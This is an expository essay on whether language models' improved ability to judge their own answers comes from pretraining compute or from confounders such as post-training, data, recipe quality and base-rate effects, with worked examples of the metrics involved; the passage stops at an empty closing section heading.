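# Confounds in attributing self-verification gains to pretraining compute

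## The claim that self-verification improves with pretraining compute

In research on large language models, self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct. Developers can use it to filter a model's answers, decide when a system should decline to answer, or select the model's better outputs as new training data. Researchers have repeatedly found that models with more pretraining compute judge their own answers better. This suggests that compute is the cause, but these models usually also differ in their later training, their data, whether a larger model served as teacher, and the answers they have to judge. Some of these differences may be confounders, meaning factors that influence self-verification and vary with compute without being effects of it.

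### Pretraining, post-training and compute

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step; current models have billions of them. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of openly released models, calls all later training post-training. For Llama 3, this meant several rounds of instruction tuning, which trains the model on sample requests with good responses, and preference training, which uses human feedback on responses to steer the model. A base model has only been pretrained. It has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions as an assistant would. Meta released Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters,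 each size both as a base model and as a post-trained "Instruct" model.

Pretraining compute is the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Researchers usually estimate it from two figures, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of every layer, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) shows. The total is about six operations per parameter per token. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4.05 ×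 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The estimate is rough. It omits the compute that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the constant anywhere between 5 and 8 in practice. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts only those active parameters. These details matter little when the compared models differ in compute by a factor of a hundred.

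Two other features of the formula matter more: it treats parameters and tokens as interchangeable, and it leaves out post-training. In *UberWeb*'s table of open models, a model with 1.17 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens has nearly the same compute as one with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, just under 2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Developers also often train all the sizes in a family on the same number of tokens, so within such a family "more pretraining compute" just means "more parameters". For example, the same table gives 36 trillion tokens for each Qwen3 model it lists, from Alibaba, at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Researchers have to add up post-training compute separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does so for both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and its total for reinforcement learning includes the compute used to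 generate the model's practice answers.

### How a model checks its own answer

To test self-verification, researchers usually sample an answer from the model, put the question and answer into a fresh prompt that asks the model whether the answer is correct, and read its verdict.

Researchers commonly read a model's verdict on an answer in one of two ways. The first uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token, so the model doesn't need to write a reply. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took the probability of the reply "True", which they named P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, added up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" and "False" and took the share for "True". The second way is to let the model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict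 or a score. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used this method, with "correct" or "incorrect" as the last word.

Neither procedure gives the model privileged access to how it reached the answer. Kadavath and colleagues point out that their models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Self-verification is ordinary grading in which the answers come from the model itself, so changing the model also changes the set of answers to be graded.

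### Measures of self-verification

Studies score this marking in several ways, and the scores can move in different directions. An invented example makes the differences concrete. Suppose a model answers one arithmetic question ten times, getting it right six times and wrong four times. It then rereads each answer and gives a probability that the answer is right:

| Model's score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
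|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Any score above 0.5 counts as acceptance, so the model accepts six answers, five right and one wrong. *Verification accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. The model accepts five right answers and rejects three wrong ones, so eight of the ten verdicts are correct, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the model accepts, here one in four, or 25%.

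A more capable model can have higher verification accuracy without being any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because more of its answers are right. A verifier that accepted every answer would score 60% on this question, and 90% on a question where nine answers in ten were right. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy of a verifier that always gives the likelier verdict. When one answer in ten is wrong, a verifier therefore needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero.

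*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size, but the example uses two groups of five. The five highest scores average 0.88 and 80% of those answers are right, a distance of 0.08. The five lowest average 0.34 and 40% are right, a distance of 0.06. The ECE is the average of the two distances, 0.07.

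*Discrimination* is the ability to score right answers higher than wrong ones, however high or low the scores are overall. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Phalod explains as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In an example with six right and four wrong answers, the right answer scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

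If the model becomes more confident and every score moves halfway towards 1, so that 0.10 becomes 0.55 and 0.90 becomes 0.95, the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. But the ECE nearly triples, to about 0.2, and the false positive rate rises to 100% because every answer is now above the 0.5 threshold.

The two properties do not always improve together in real models either. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that calibration error fell as models grew, yet median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. Calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a confidence level that was already high, not because the larger models hedged more. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models on three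 question sets and found that accuracy rose with size while AUROC showed no systematic trend. On MMLU, a broad academic test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got about 64% of questions right and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model about 35%, but the small model's best AUROC was 0.72 and the large model's 0.62. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the large model had the higher AUROC, 0.71 to 0.62. The five models come from several developers with different training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate compute, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a gain in accuracy is also a gain in discrimination.

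The measure behind the main form of the compute claim is the *generation-verification gap*, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define as the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering by a verifier's judgement, minus their accuracy before filtering. Let f be the model that generates answers and g the model that verifies them. Let u(x, y) be 1 if answer y to question x is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let J(f) be the average of u over all questions and sampled answers, which is simply accuracy. The verifier gives each answer a score û. A weight function w turns the score into a decision, for instance 1 (keep) above a threshold and 0 (discard) below it. Write f[w(û)] for the answers that remain. Then

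gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û)]) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. In the example, accuracy before filtering is 60%. Five of the six accepted answers are right, so accuracy after filtering is 83.3% and the gap is 23.3 percentage points. The gap is negative if a model rejects a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

With the same fixed cut-off of 0.5, the self-assured version of the model accepts all ten answers and the gap drops to zero. If the researcher instead keeps the six answers with the highest scores, the gap is still 23.3 points. Shifting the scores without changing their order can therefore change a gap computed with a fixed cut-off, but not one computed from ranks.

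Song and colleagues add a second version because a strong model has little room to improve. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The *relative gap* therefore divides the gap on each question by the room left on that question, and then averages over questions:

relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [a′(x) − a(x)] / [1 − a(x)]

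where a(x) is the accuracy on question x before filtering and a′(x) the accuracy after it. In the example the room left is 40 points, so the relative gap is 23.3 / 40, or 58%. Take a second question on which nine answers in ten are right, and let the model reject only the wrong one. The gap is 10 points, less than half as large as before, but the relative gap is 100%.

The relative gap depends on whether the division comes before or after the averaging. Dividing for each of these two questions and then averaging gives 79%, whereas dividing the average gap by the average room for improvement gives 67%. Readers therefore can't calculate a published relative gap from a model's overall accuracy and overall gap, and questions that the model nearly always gets right can strongly affect it.

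Other authors use the same name or the same idea for different quantities. Davidson and colleagues count at least three distinct phenomena under "generation-verification gap". For single answers, they define the self-improvement version as verification accuracy minus generation accuracy, which gives 20 points in the ten-answer example. Lu and colleagues use "verifier gain", which is the share of right answers among all accepted answers in a dataset minus the share of right answers overall. This resembles Song and colleagues' gap but pools answers across questions. If a model always gets one question right and another wrong, and accepts all its answers to the first and none to the second, its verifier gain is 50 points. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the filter achieves nothing, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on either question.

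AUROC has the same problem when a study scores one answer per question, as Phalod does and as Kapikiran and colleagues do, because a model can then score well by detecting which questions are hard. AUROC also depends a good deal on the choice of questions. In Phalod's tests, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.667 on TruthfulQA.

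### The result in *Mind the Gap*

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made an early form of the claim. They tested four models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule compute rose 65-fold from the smallest to the largest. Most measures of P(True) improved with size, which they took as a sign that verification was improving faster than generation. However, they wrote about model size rather than compute, and they tested only one series of models.

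Song and colleagues stated the claim in terms of compute and tested it on models from several developers. Their paper circulated from late 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen family (versions 1.5, 2 and 2.5), Meta's Llama family (versions 2, 3 and 3.1) and Yi-1.5. The main tests used GSM8K, with 1,320 school-level word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder mathematics problems. Each model generated 128 answers to every question, with four worked examples in the prompt, and then checked each of its answers once.

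The checks were of three kinds:

- In the multiple-choice check the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" serves as the score, much like P(True).
- In the chain-of-thought check it writes out a justification and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a mark from 1 to 10.
- In the tournament it compares answers in pairs, and the preferred one goes through to the next round.

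For the first two kinds, Song and colleagues filtered with fixed thresholds, such as a score of at least 8. For the multiple-choice check, they also filtered by rank within each question.

With some of these checks, especially the chain-of-thought score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues plot the gap against the logarithm of FLOPs separately for each model family and conjecture that the relation is linear, so every tenfold increase in compute would add the same number of percentage points. The multiple-choice check gave erratic results and made some medium-sized models' answers worse. The pattern held at different sampling temperatures, which control how varied the answers are, with one exception that Song and colleagues attribute to noise.

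The absolute gap showed no such trend. In the Qwen-1.5 family, for example, when only GSM8K answers with a mark of 8 or more were kept, the relative gap rose, with one dip, from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion. The absolute gap was already 2.1 points at 4 billion parameters and only 2.5 at 72 billion. Filtering therefore improved the larger model's accuracy by hardly more than the smaller one's, but the gain grew in proportion to the errors that were left. That growth may not reflect better judgement, since the denominator shrinks as models get better at the problems themselves.

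The trend also depends on the task, and the evidence for a steady rise comes from mathematics problems. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the gap stayed near zero in every family, although the models answered a fair share of the questions correctly. On Sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing, and only one of the biggest, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, showed a large gap of 17 points.

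The lines are better supported for some model families than for others. Qwen-1.5 has seven sizes, but Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 have three each, and three unrelated numbers fall in rising order one time in six. Because the families agree, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but their agreement is little evidence for the shape of any one line. Checking each answer only once also adds noise. Song and colleagues acknowledge that several checks would have been better and that they lacked the computing budget. When they repeated the check 64 times on a small set of answers, the bigger models nearly always gave the same verdict on the same answer, while results for the smaller ones were more mixed. If small models are less consistent, a single check will understate what they could do with several, which may account for some of the slope.

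Song and colleagues used base models to avoid the confounding effect of post-training, and their results were noisier when they repeated part of the work on chat versions. They warn that the slope may differ between model families, which implies that something besides compute affects the measure. Because the generator and verifier change together in self-verification, they also ran a test that changes only one of them. The study is observational because they measured models that other people had built and did not vary compute themselves.

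Summaries of the finding tend to omit these qualifications. The abstract refers to "a variant" of the gap that scales with pretraining FLOPs. Lu and colleagues, who found that newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, describe the earlier finding as gaps increasing with pretraining FLOPs, without the word "relative". Readers can then easily move from the observation that the measure rises with compute across models to the inference at issue, that compute improves self-judgement.

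## What it would mean for pretraining compute to be the cause

The claim that pretraining compute improves self-verification is a prediction about a change. If a developer had trained the same model with ten times the compute and altered nothing else, apart from whatever the extra compute itself brought about, the model would judge its own answers better. Outside the few experiments that hold the recipe fixed, nobody gets to see both versions, so researchers compare different models instead. The inference from such a comparison runs as follows:

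1. Across released models, self-verification rises with pretraining compute.
2. Nothing else that affects self-verification varies with compute, except things that compute itself changes.
3. Therefore more pretraining compute raises self-verification.

The rise in step 1 is real for some measures and tasks, chiefly the relative gap on mathematics problems. Step 2 is doubtful because a developer who can afford a larger training run can usually also afford better data and longer post-training, and either could improve a model's judgement of its answers. Song and colleagues removed differences in post-training by testing base models, but base models can still differ in architecture and training text.

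### Confounders, mediators, effect modifiers and artefacts

A third variable can complicate the comparison in several ways, and each calls for a different response from the analyst.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a likely *confounder*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. If the developers with the largest pretraining budgets also do the most reinforcement learning, a chart of released models against pretraining compute will show the combined gain from both, so an analyst should remove the influence of reinforcement learning.

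A *mediator* is something through which compute has its effect. Skill at solving problems is the obvious one, since a model that can solve a problem can often check an answer by working the problem again. Comparing only models of equal accuracy excludes this part of the effect. That is a reasonable way to test whether compute improves judgement beyond what better problem solving would explain, but it underestimates the total effect of compute.

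An *effect modifier* changes how much difference compute makes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer with the older LSTM architecture at a range of training budgets. According to Epoch AI's discussion of the results in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOPs and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extra compute therefore helps the transformer more than the LSTM, and an average over both would not describe either one accurately. Song and colleagues similarly warn that the slope may differ between model families.

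A *measurement artefact* changes the score without changing the ability. Pretraining loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the loss goes up, even for an equally good model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's published loss figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

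Differences in instruction following may also distort self-verification scores. The smallest models that Song and colleagues tested, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, solved some of the problems but had a gap of zero or less with nearly every kind of check. Song and colleagues suggest that self-improvement needs a minimum of instruction following and reasoning. If the small models mainly lack instruction following, their low scores partly reflect a failure to do the checking task as prompted, and some of the slope reflects a change in how well the test measures verification.

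### Release date as a common cause

Training budgets have grown over the years while recipes have changed, so newer models tend to have larger budgets and newer recipes. Release date is a proxy for everything developers had learned, collected or bought by then, so it acts as a common cause of both in any chart that mixes old and new models, even though the date itself has no effect on a model.

Recipe changes also tend to happen together. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the split between "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" models covers several changes within the same few months. Developers did more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out reasoning before answering and used more compute while answering. An analyst who knows only the dates cannot tell which of these changes mattered.

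*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a newer recipe can improve a model. It covers 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear function that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, from the model's release date and the pretraining loss of its base model. Between two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace remained with pretraining loss held constant. The sample is small, the index measures general capability rather than self-verification specifically, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed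 models. Still, a recipe effect of that size would be large enough to distort a trend in self-verification.

Comparing only models from the same year does not fully solve the problem. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in smaller experiments. Because they give more compute to the more promising algorithms, algorithm quality and compute are correlated even among models released in the same month.

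Newer models do not always use more training compute. GPT-5, for example, used less than GPT-4.5, according to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. Such cases let an analyst see what a newer recipe does without more compute. Comparisons within one model family instead vary compute while keeping the release date the same, though a developer may still treat the sizes differently, for example by using the largest model as a teacher for the smaller ones.

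### The size and direction of the bias

Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives its size. Let V be a model's self-verification score in percentage points, log C the base-10 logarithm of its pretraining compute, and R a number that sums up the quality of its recipe. Leaving out a constant and random noise, suppose that

V = β log C + γR

Here β is the gain from ten times more compute with the recipe held fixed, and γ is the gain from one more unit of recipe quality with compute held fixed. Suppose also that recipe quality follows compute across released models, so that

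R = δ log C + e

where e is the part of recipe quality that has nothing to do with compute. Putting the second equation into the first gives

V = (β + γδ) log C + γe

An analyst who has no measure of R and fits a line to V and log C will therefore find a slope of β + γδ. The bias, γδ, disappears only if the recipe makes no difference (γ = 0) or does not vary with compute (δ = 0).

If β = 2, γ = 6 and δ = 0.5, the measured slope is 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, and compute contributes 2 of those points. The table shows this calculation for three hypothetical models, with scores given relative to the smallest model's score.

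| Pretraining compute | Recipe quality R | Score with the smallest model's recipe | Score as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOPs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOPs | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10^25 FLOPs | 1 | 4 | 10 |

A tidy trend does not rule out this error, since the released models lie on a perfectly straight line. A larger sample would not remove it either, because a hundred more models with the same link between recipe and budget would only make the estimate of 5 more precise.

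Whitfill's analysis applies the same reasoning to pretraining loss. If laboratories that train on more tokens also make better use of each token, loss falls for both reasons, but a model fitted without the hidden quality term attributes the whole drop to the number of tokens. The error can be large. Epoch AI's guide to software progress says the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower than its author estimated in an earlier paper, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time.

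The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose developers reserve their best recipes for small models, which sell in large numbers and are cheap to run, so that R falls by a third of a unit with each tenfold increase in compute. With β and γ as before, the measured slope is 2 + 6 × (−1/3) = 0. The chart would be flat even though ten times more compute would add 2 points to any of the models. If R fell by half a unit, the slope would be −1, and more compute would appear to lower scores.

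The effects also cancel if developers apply a harmful recipe step more heavily to their largest models, such as a form of post-training that makes models overconfident (γ = −4) and whose use rises with compute at δ = 0.5. A flat trend is therefore no more reliable than a steep one as evidence about whether compute has an effect.

In principle, analysts could fix this by measuring recipe quality, R, and including it in the regression, but nobody has a single scale for it, so they use stand-ins such as the release date. When compute budgets and release dates rise almost together, the data contain little information about which of them matters, and small changes in the sample can change the estimate a lot.

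### Whether more data counts as more compute

Under the 6ND rule, a developer can increase compute by adding parameters, training tokens, or both. More tokens usually means more text, so whether the amount of data is a confounder or part of the treatment depends on what someone wants to know.

A developer deciding whether to fund a larger run needs to know the effect of scaling up in the ordinary way, with model and data growing together. The extra text is part of that treatment, so holding it fixed would leave out some of the effect. A scientist may instead want to know whether a bigger network learns to judge answers better from the same text, which does require holding the data fixed. The four models that Kadavath and colleagues tested were all trained on the same number of tokens, so their results concern the number of parameters and only partly answer the developer's question.

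The kind of text matters separately from the amount. If the larger models happened to be trained on cleaner text or more mathematics, and the smaller ones could have been too, the difference in mixture is a confounder for both the developer and the scientist. The case is harder when a larger run needs more good text than exists and the developer fills the shortfall with text written by models. The larger budget then causes the change in mixture, so the change counts as part of the effect of compute for the funding decision, but the scientist still has to control for it.

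Wang (2026) argues in *Coupled Scaling* that a valid comparison has to specify how data, compute and training time change along the chosen axis. Fixing the number of tokens per parameter, for example, means that larger models also see more text. Describing an experiment as using "more compute" is therefore incomplete without stating what the extra compute was used for.

### Whether post-training creates the ability or brings it out

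A similar difficulty arises with post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) raises the idea only as speculation about reinforcement learning, and asks whether the gains would soon run out if it were true.

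The difference between GPT-4o and o3 does not show whether post-training created the ability or drew out one that was already there, because we would expect a higher score at the same pretraining loss in both cases. A better test would measure how little effort it takes to get good self-judgement from a base model. If a few graded examples in the prompt or a brief round of fine-tuning were enough, the ability was probably there already. If it appeared only after long training on checking tasks, it would be more natural to say that post-training created it.

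If post-training only brings out abilities a model already has, unequal post-training is a measurement problem. To find out what pretraining compute contributed to each model, researchers would need to elicit every model's judgement equally well and compare the best scores. Song and colleagues gave their base models four worked examples in the prompt for generating and checking answers, which may fall well short of eliciting a small model's best judgement. If post-training instead creates the ability, it is itself a cause, and it becomes a confounder wherever it varies with pretraining compute.

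Someone choosing a released model for a product doesn't need to decide between these views, because that choice depends on how well the finished model checks its work. A developer dividing a budget needs to know how much the next unit of spending on each stage would add.

The truth may well be a mixture in which post-training adds more to a stronger base model. The formula then needs a further term:

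V = β log C + γR + κR log C

A tenfold increase in compute now adds β + κR points, so its effect depends on the recipe. With β = 2 and κ = 3, it adds 2 points to base models (R = 0) and 5 to fully post-trained ones (R = 1). Both are correct causal effects, but there is no longer a unique way to divide the gain between pretraining and post-training, because the κ term contributes only when a model has had both.

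### What the compute figure misses

The argument so far has assumed that log C is known and means the same thing for every model, but neither assumption fully holds in practice.

*Size and tokens.* The 6ND rule treats parameters and tokens as interchangeable, but some ways of dividing a compute budget between them work much better than others. Epoch AI's guide attributes most of the efficiency gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies to two innovations, the move from LSTMs to transformers and "Chinchilla rebalancing", a change in how developers split compute between model size and data. A model with a badly divided budget can therefore perform worse than another trained with the same compute.

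A sparse mixture-of-experts model might have 1 trillion parameters but use only 50 billion of them on any one token. Counting all the parameters in the 6ND rule gives twenty times as much compute as counting only the active ones, which moves the model 1.3 orders of magnitude along the compute axis. Counting only active parameters gives the right compute, but it treats the model as equivalent to a dense one with 50 billion parameters, and sparse models generally perform better than that. The advantage may also grow with scale. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up efficiency gains of 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOPs and fourfold at 10^25. If developers use sparse designs mainly for their largest models, some of the slope comes from the design rather than from compute.

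*Disclosure.* Analysts often do not know the training compute of closed models and have to estimate it. Random errors in log C make the measured slope too shallow. In the simplest case the true slope shrinks by the factor

variance of true log C / (variance of true log C + variance of the errors)

If random errors in the compute estimates have a quarter of the variance of the true values, a true slope of 2 appears as 1.6. Systematic errors can instead make the slope too steep, as when analysts underestimate the budgets of the largest models and so compress the upper end of the compute axis.

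Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express this reduction as a compute-equivalent gain. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a gain of 2 means that an improved algorithm reaches the same loss with half the compute. A model's *effective compute* is its actual compute multiplied by this gain. According to Epoch AI's guide, estimates of the yearly gain in pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The guide's author gives a best guess of around tenfold per year with post-training included, and a plausible range of 2 to 50.

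Redwood Research cites an estimate that training efficiency, measured by the compute needed to reach a given loss, improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model released two years later with ten times the FLOPs has 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 times the effective compute, or 1.95 tenfold steps. If each step adds 2 points to self-verification, the newer model scores 3.9 points higher. On a chart of scores against ordinary FLOPs, all 3.9 points appear to come from a single tenfold increase. This is the same omitted-variable bias as before, with efficiency as the omitted variable instead of R.

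Multiplying every model's compute by a factor for its release year would not fix the figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that innovations whose benefit depends on scale account for close to 90% of the gains by 2023, measured in logarithmic terms, and that small models have progressed far more slowly than researchers had assumed. A single yearly factor would therefore overstate the gains for small models. Epoch AI's guide also argues that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, correcting for efficiency would largely mean correcting for training data.

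### Pretraining loss in place of compute

Researchers can avoid these problems by putting pretraining loss on the horizontal axis. Loss reflects what pretraining achieved, regardless of how much compute it used. It is calculated by taking the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text, then averaging the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Raschka notes that this average is the "log-perplexity" on OpenAI's charts.

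Outsiders had little data until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The evaluation organisation METR then analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

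The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows dates, and Raschka would still like to see the same plot against training FLOPs. Without that plot, we can't tell whether the break comes from larger runs, better methods or both. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that both contributed, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research just as it began a series of larger runs. If that is right, compute and methods improved together at OpenAI, and separating their effects would take further experiments, even with access to its internal records.

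The record is more informative about post-training. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss chart has weaknesses, including a small sample of held-out text. Newer models may also have an advantage on a code test because they train on more code. But measuring loss on web or miscellaneous text instead hardly changed Ivanov's results, which suggests that this matters less than one might think.

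In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer responds to OpenAI with that company's own loss curve (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Loss is therefore a cleaner measure of the pretrained model than any score of the finished product, but two models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do once training is complete.

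Loss is a mediator between compute and self-verification, since compute affects judgement partly by improving prediction. Better data or a better architecture can also lower loss at the same compute budget. A plot of self-verification against loss could therefore show that better pretrained models judge themselves better, but not whether compute, data or architecture made them better pretrained. Neither OpenAI's chart nor Ivanov's regression includes self-verification scores.

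## How the answers being judged change as models improve

In self-verification, each model judges its own answers. A better solver produces fewer wrong answers, and those that remain tend to be harder to spot. Both changes affect its verification scores even if it is no better at judging.

### Fewer wrong answers to find

Song and colleagues report that Llama-2 7B got 11.64% of its GSM8K answers right and Qwen-2 72B got 81.69% right. A verifier that accepted every answer would be correct about 12% of the time on Llama's answers and 82% of the time on Qwen's. Its accuracy would rise by 70 percentage points even though it had no ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

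This base-rate effect depends on which verdict the verifier favours. A verifier that rejected every answer would score 88% on the Llama answers and 18% on the Qwen answers. In practice, models tend to accept answers. Song and colleagues plotted the marks out of 10 that a subset of their models gave to their own answers, and the most common mark was 10 for every model.

Models also lean toward accepting answers when they judge other models' work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps in solutions that three leading models wrote to recent olympiad problems. The mathematicians marked 58% of the steps correct, so a verifier that accepts every step would be 58% accurate. Weak verifiers accepted nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B was 61% accurate, and its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones.

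Pandit and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right steps that the verifier accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. A verifier that accepts every step scores 50% however many steps are right, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%. Studies that report only plain verification accuracy across models of different strength cannot show whether judgement improved.

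### The effect on the relative gap

The relative gap also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that a model gets a share p of its answers to a question right. As a verifier, it accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is then pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]. Subtracting p and dividing by the room left for improvement, 1 − p, gives

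relative gap = p(t − f) / [pt + (1 − p)f]

If t and f are fixed and t is larger than f, this quantity rises with p. The table shows a hypothetical verifier that always accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Accuracy before filtering | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after filtering | 18% | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| Absolute gap (points) | 8.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 |
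| Relative gap | 9% | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| Verification accuracy | 62% | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The verifier is equally good in every column, yet its relative gap grows fivefold. If larger models solve more problems and their wrong answers are no harder to reject, the relative gap will rise with compute even when judgement does not improve.

The Qwen-1.5 results with a cut-off of 8 illustrate this. The absolute gap was 2.14 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.47 for the 72-billion one. Their accuracies before filtering were 50.21% and 74.55%, which left 49.79 and 25.45 points of room for improvement. Dividing the average gap by the average room gives 4.3% and 9.7%, a rise of 5.4 points. If the gap had stayed at 2.14, the smaller room alone would have raised the ratio to 8.4%, an increase of 4.1 points.

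The published relative gaps, averaged over questions, also slightly more than double, from 6.92% to 14.96%. An exact breakdown would require each model's accuracy on every question.

There is still a good argument for dividing the gap by the room left for improvement. If a strong model's few remaining errors are subtle, as Song and colleagues expect, keeping the absolute gap constant is an achievement, and a measure that ignored this would underrate strong models.

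The formula gives this argument some support. If all GSM8K questions were equally hard, the 4-billion-parameter model's figures would mean that it accepted wrong answers 92% as often as right ones. At the same ratio, the 72-billion-parameter model would have had an absolute gap of only 1.6 points. Its actual gap was 2.47 points, which implies a ratio of 87%.

In the Qwen-2 family, the absolute gap fell from 2.78 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.08 at 72 billion. If the ratio had stayed the same, the gap would have fallen further, to 1.6. The larger models therefore seem somewhat better at separating right from wrong answers, but the improvement is much smaller than the doubling of the relative gap suggests. This estimate is rough because real questions vary greatly in difficulty.

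### Changing the generator and the verifier separately

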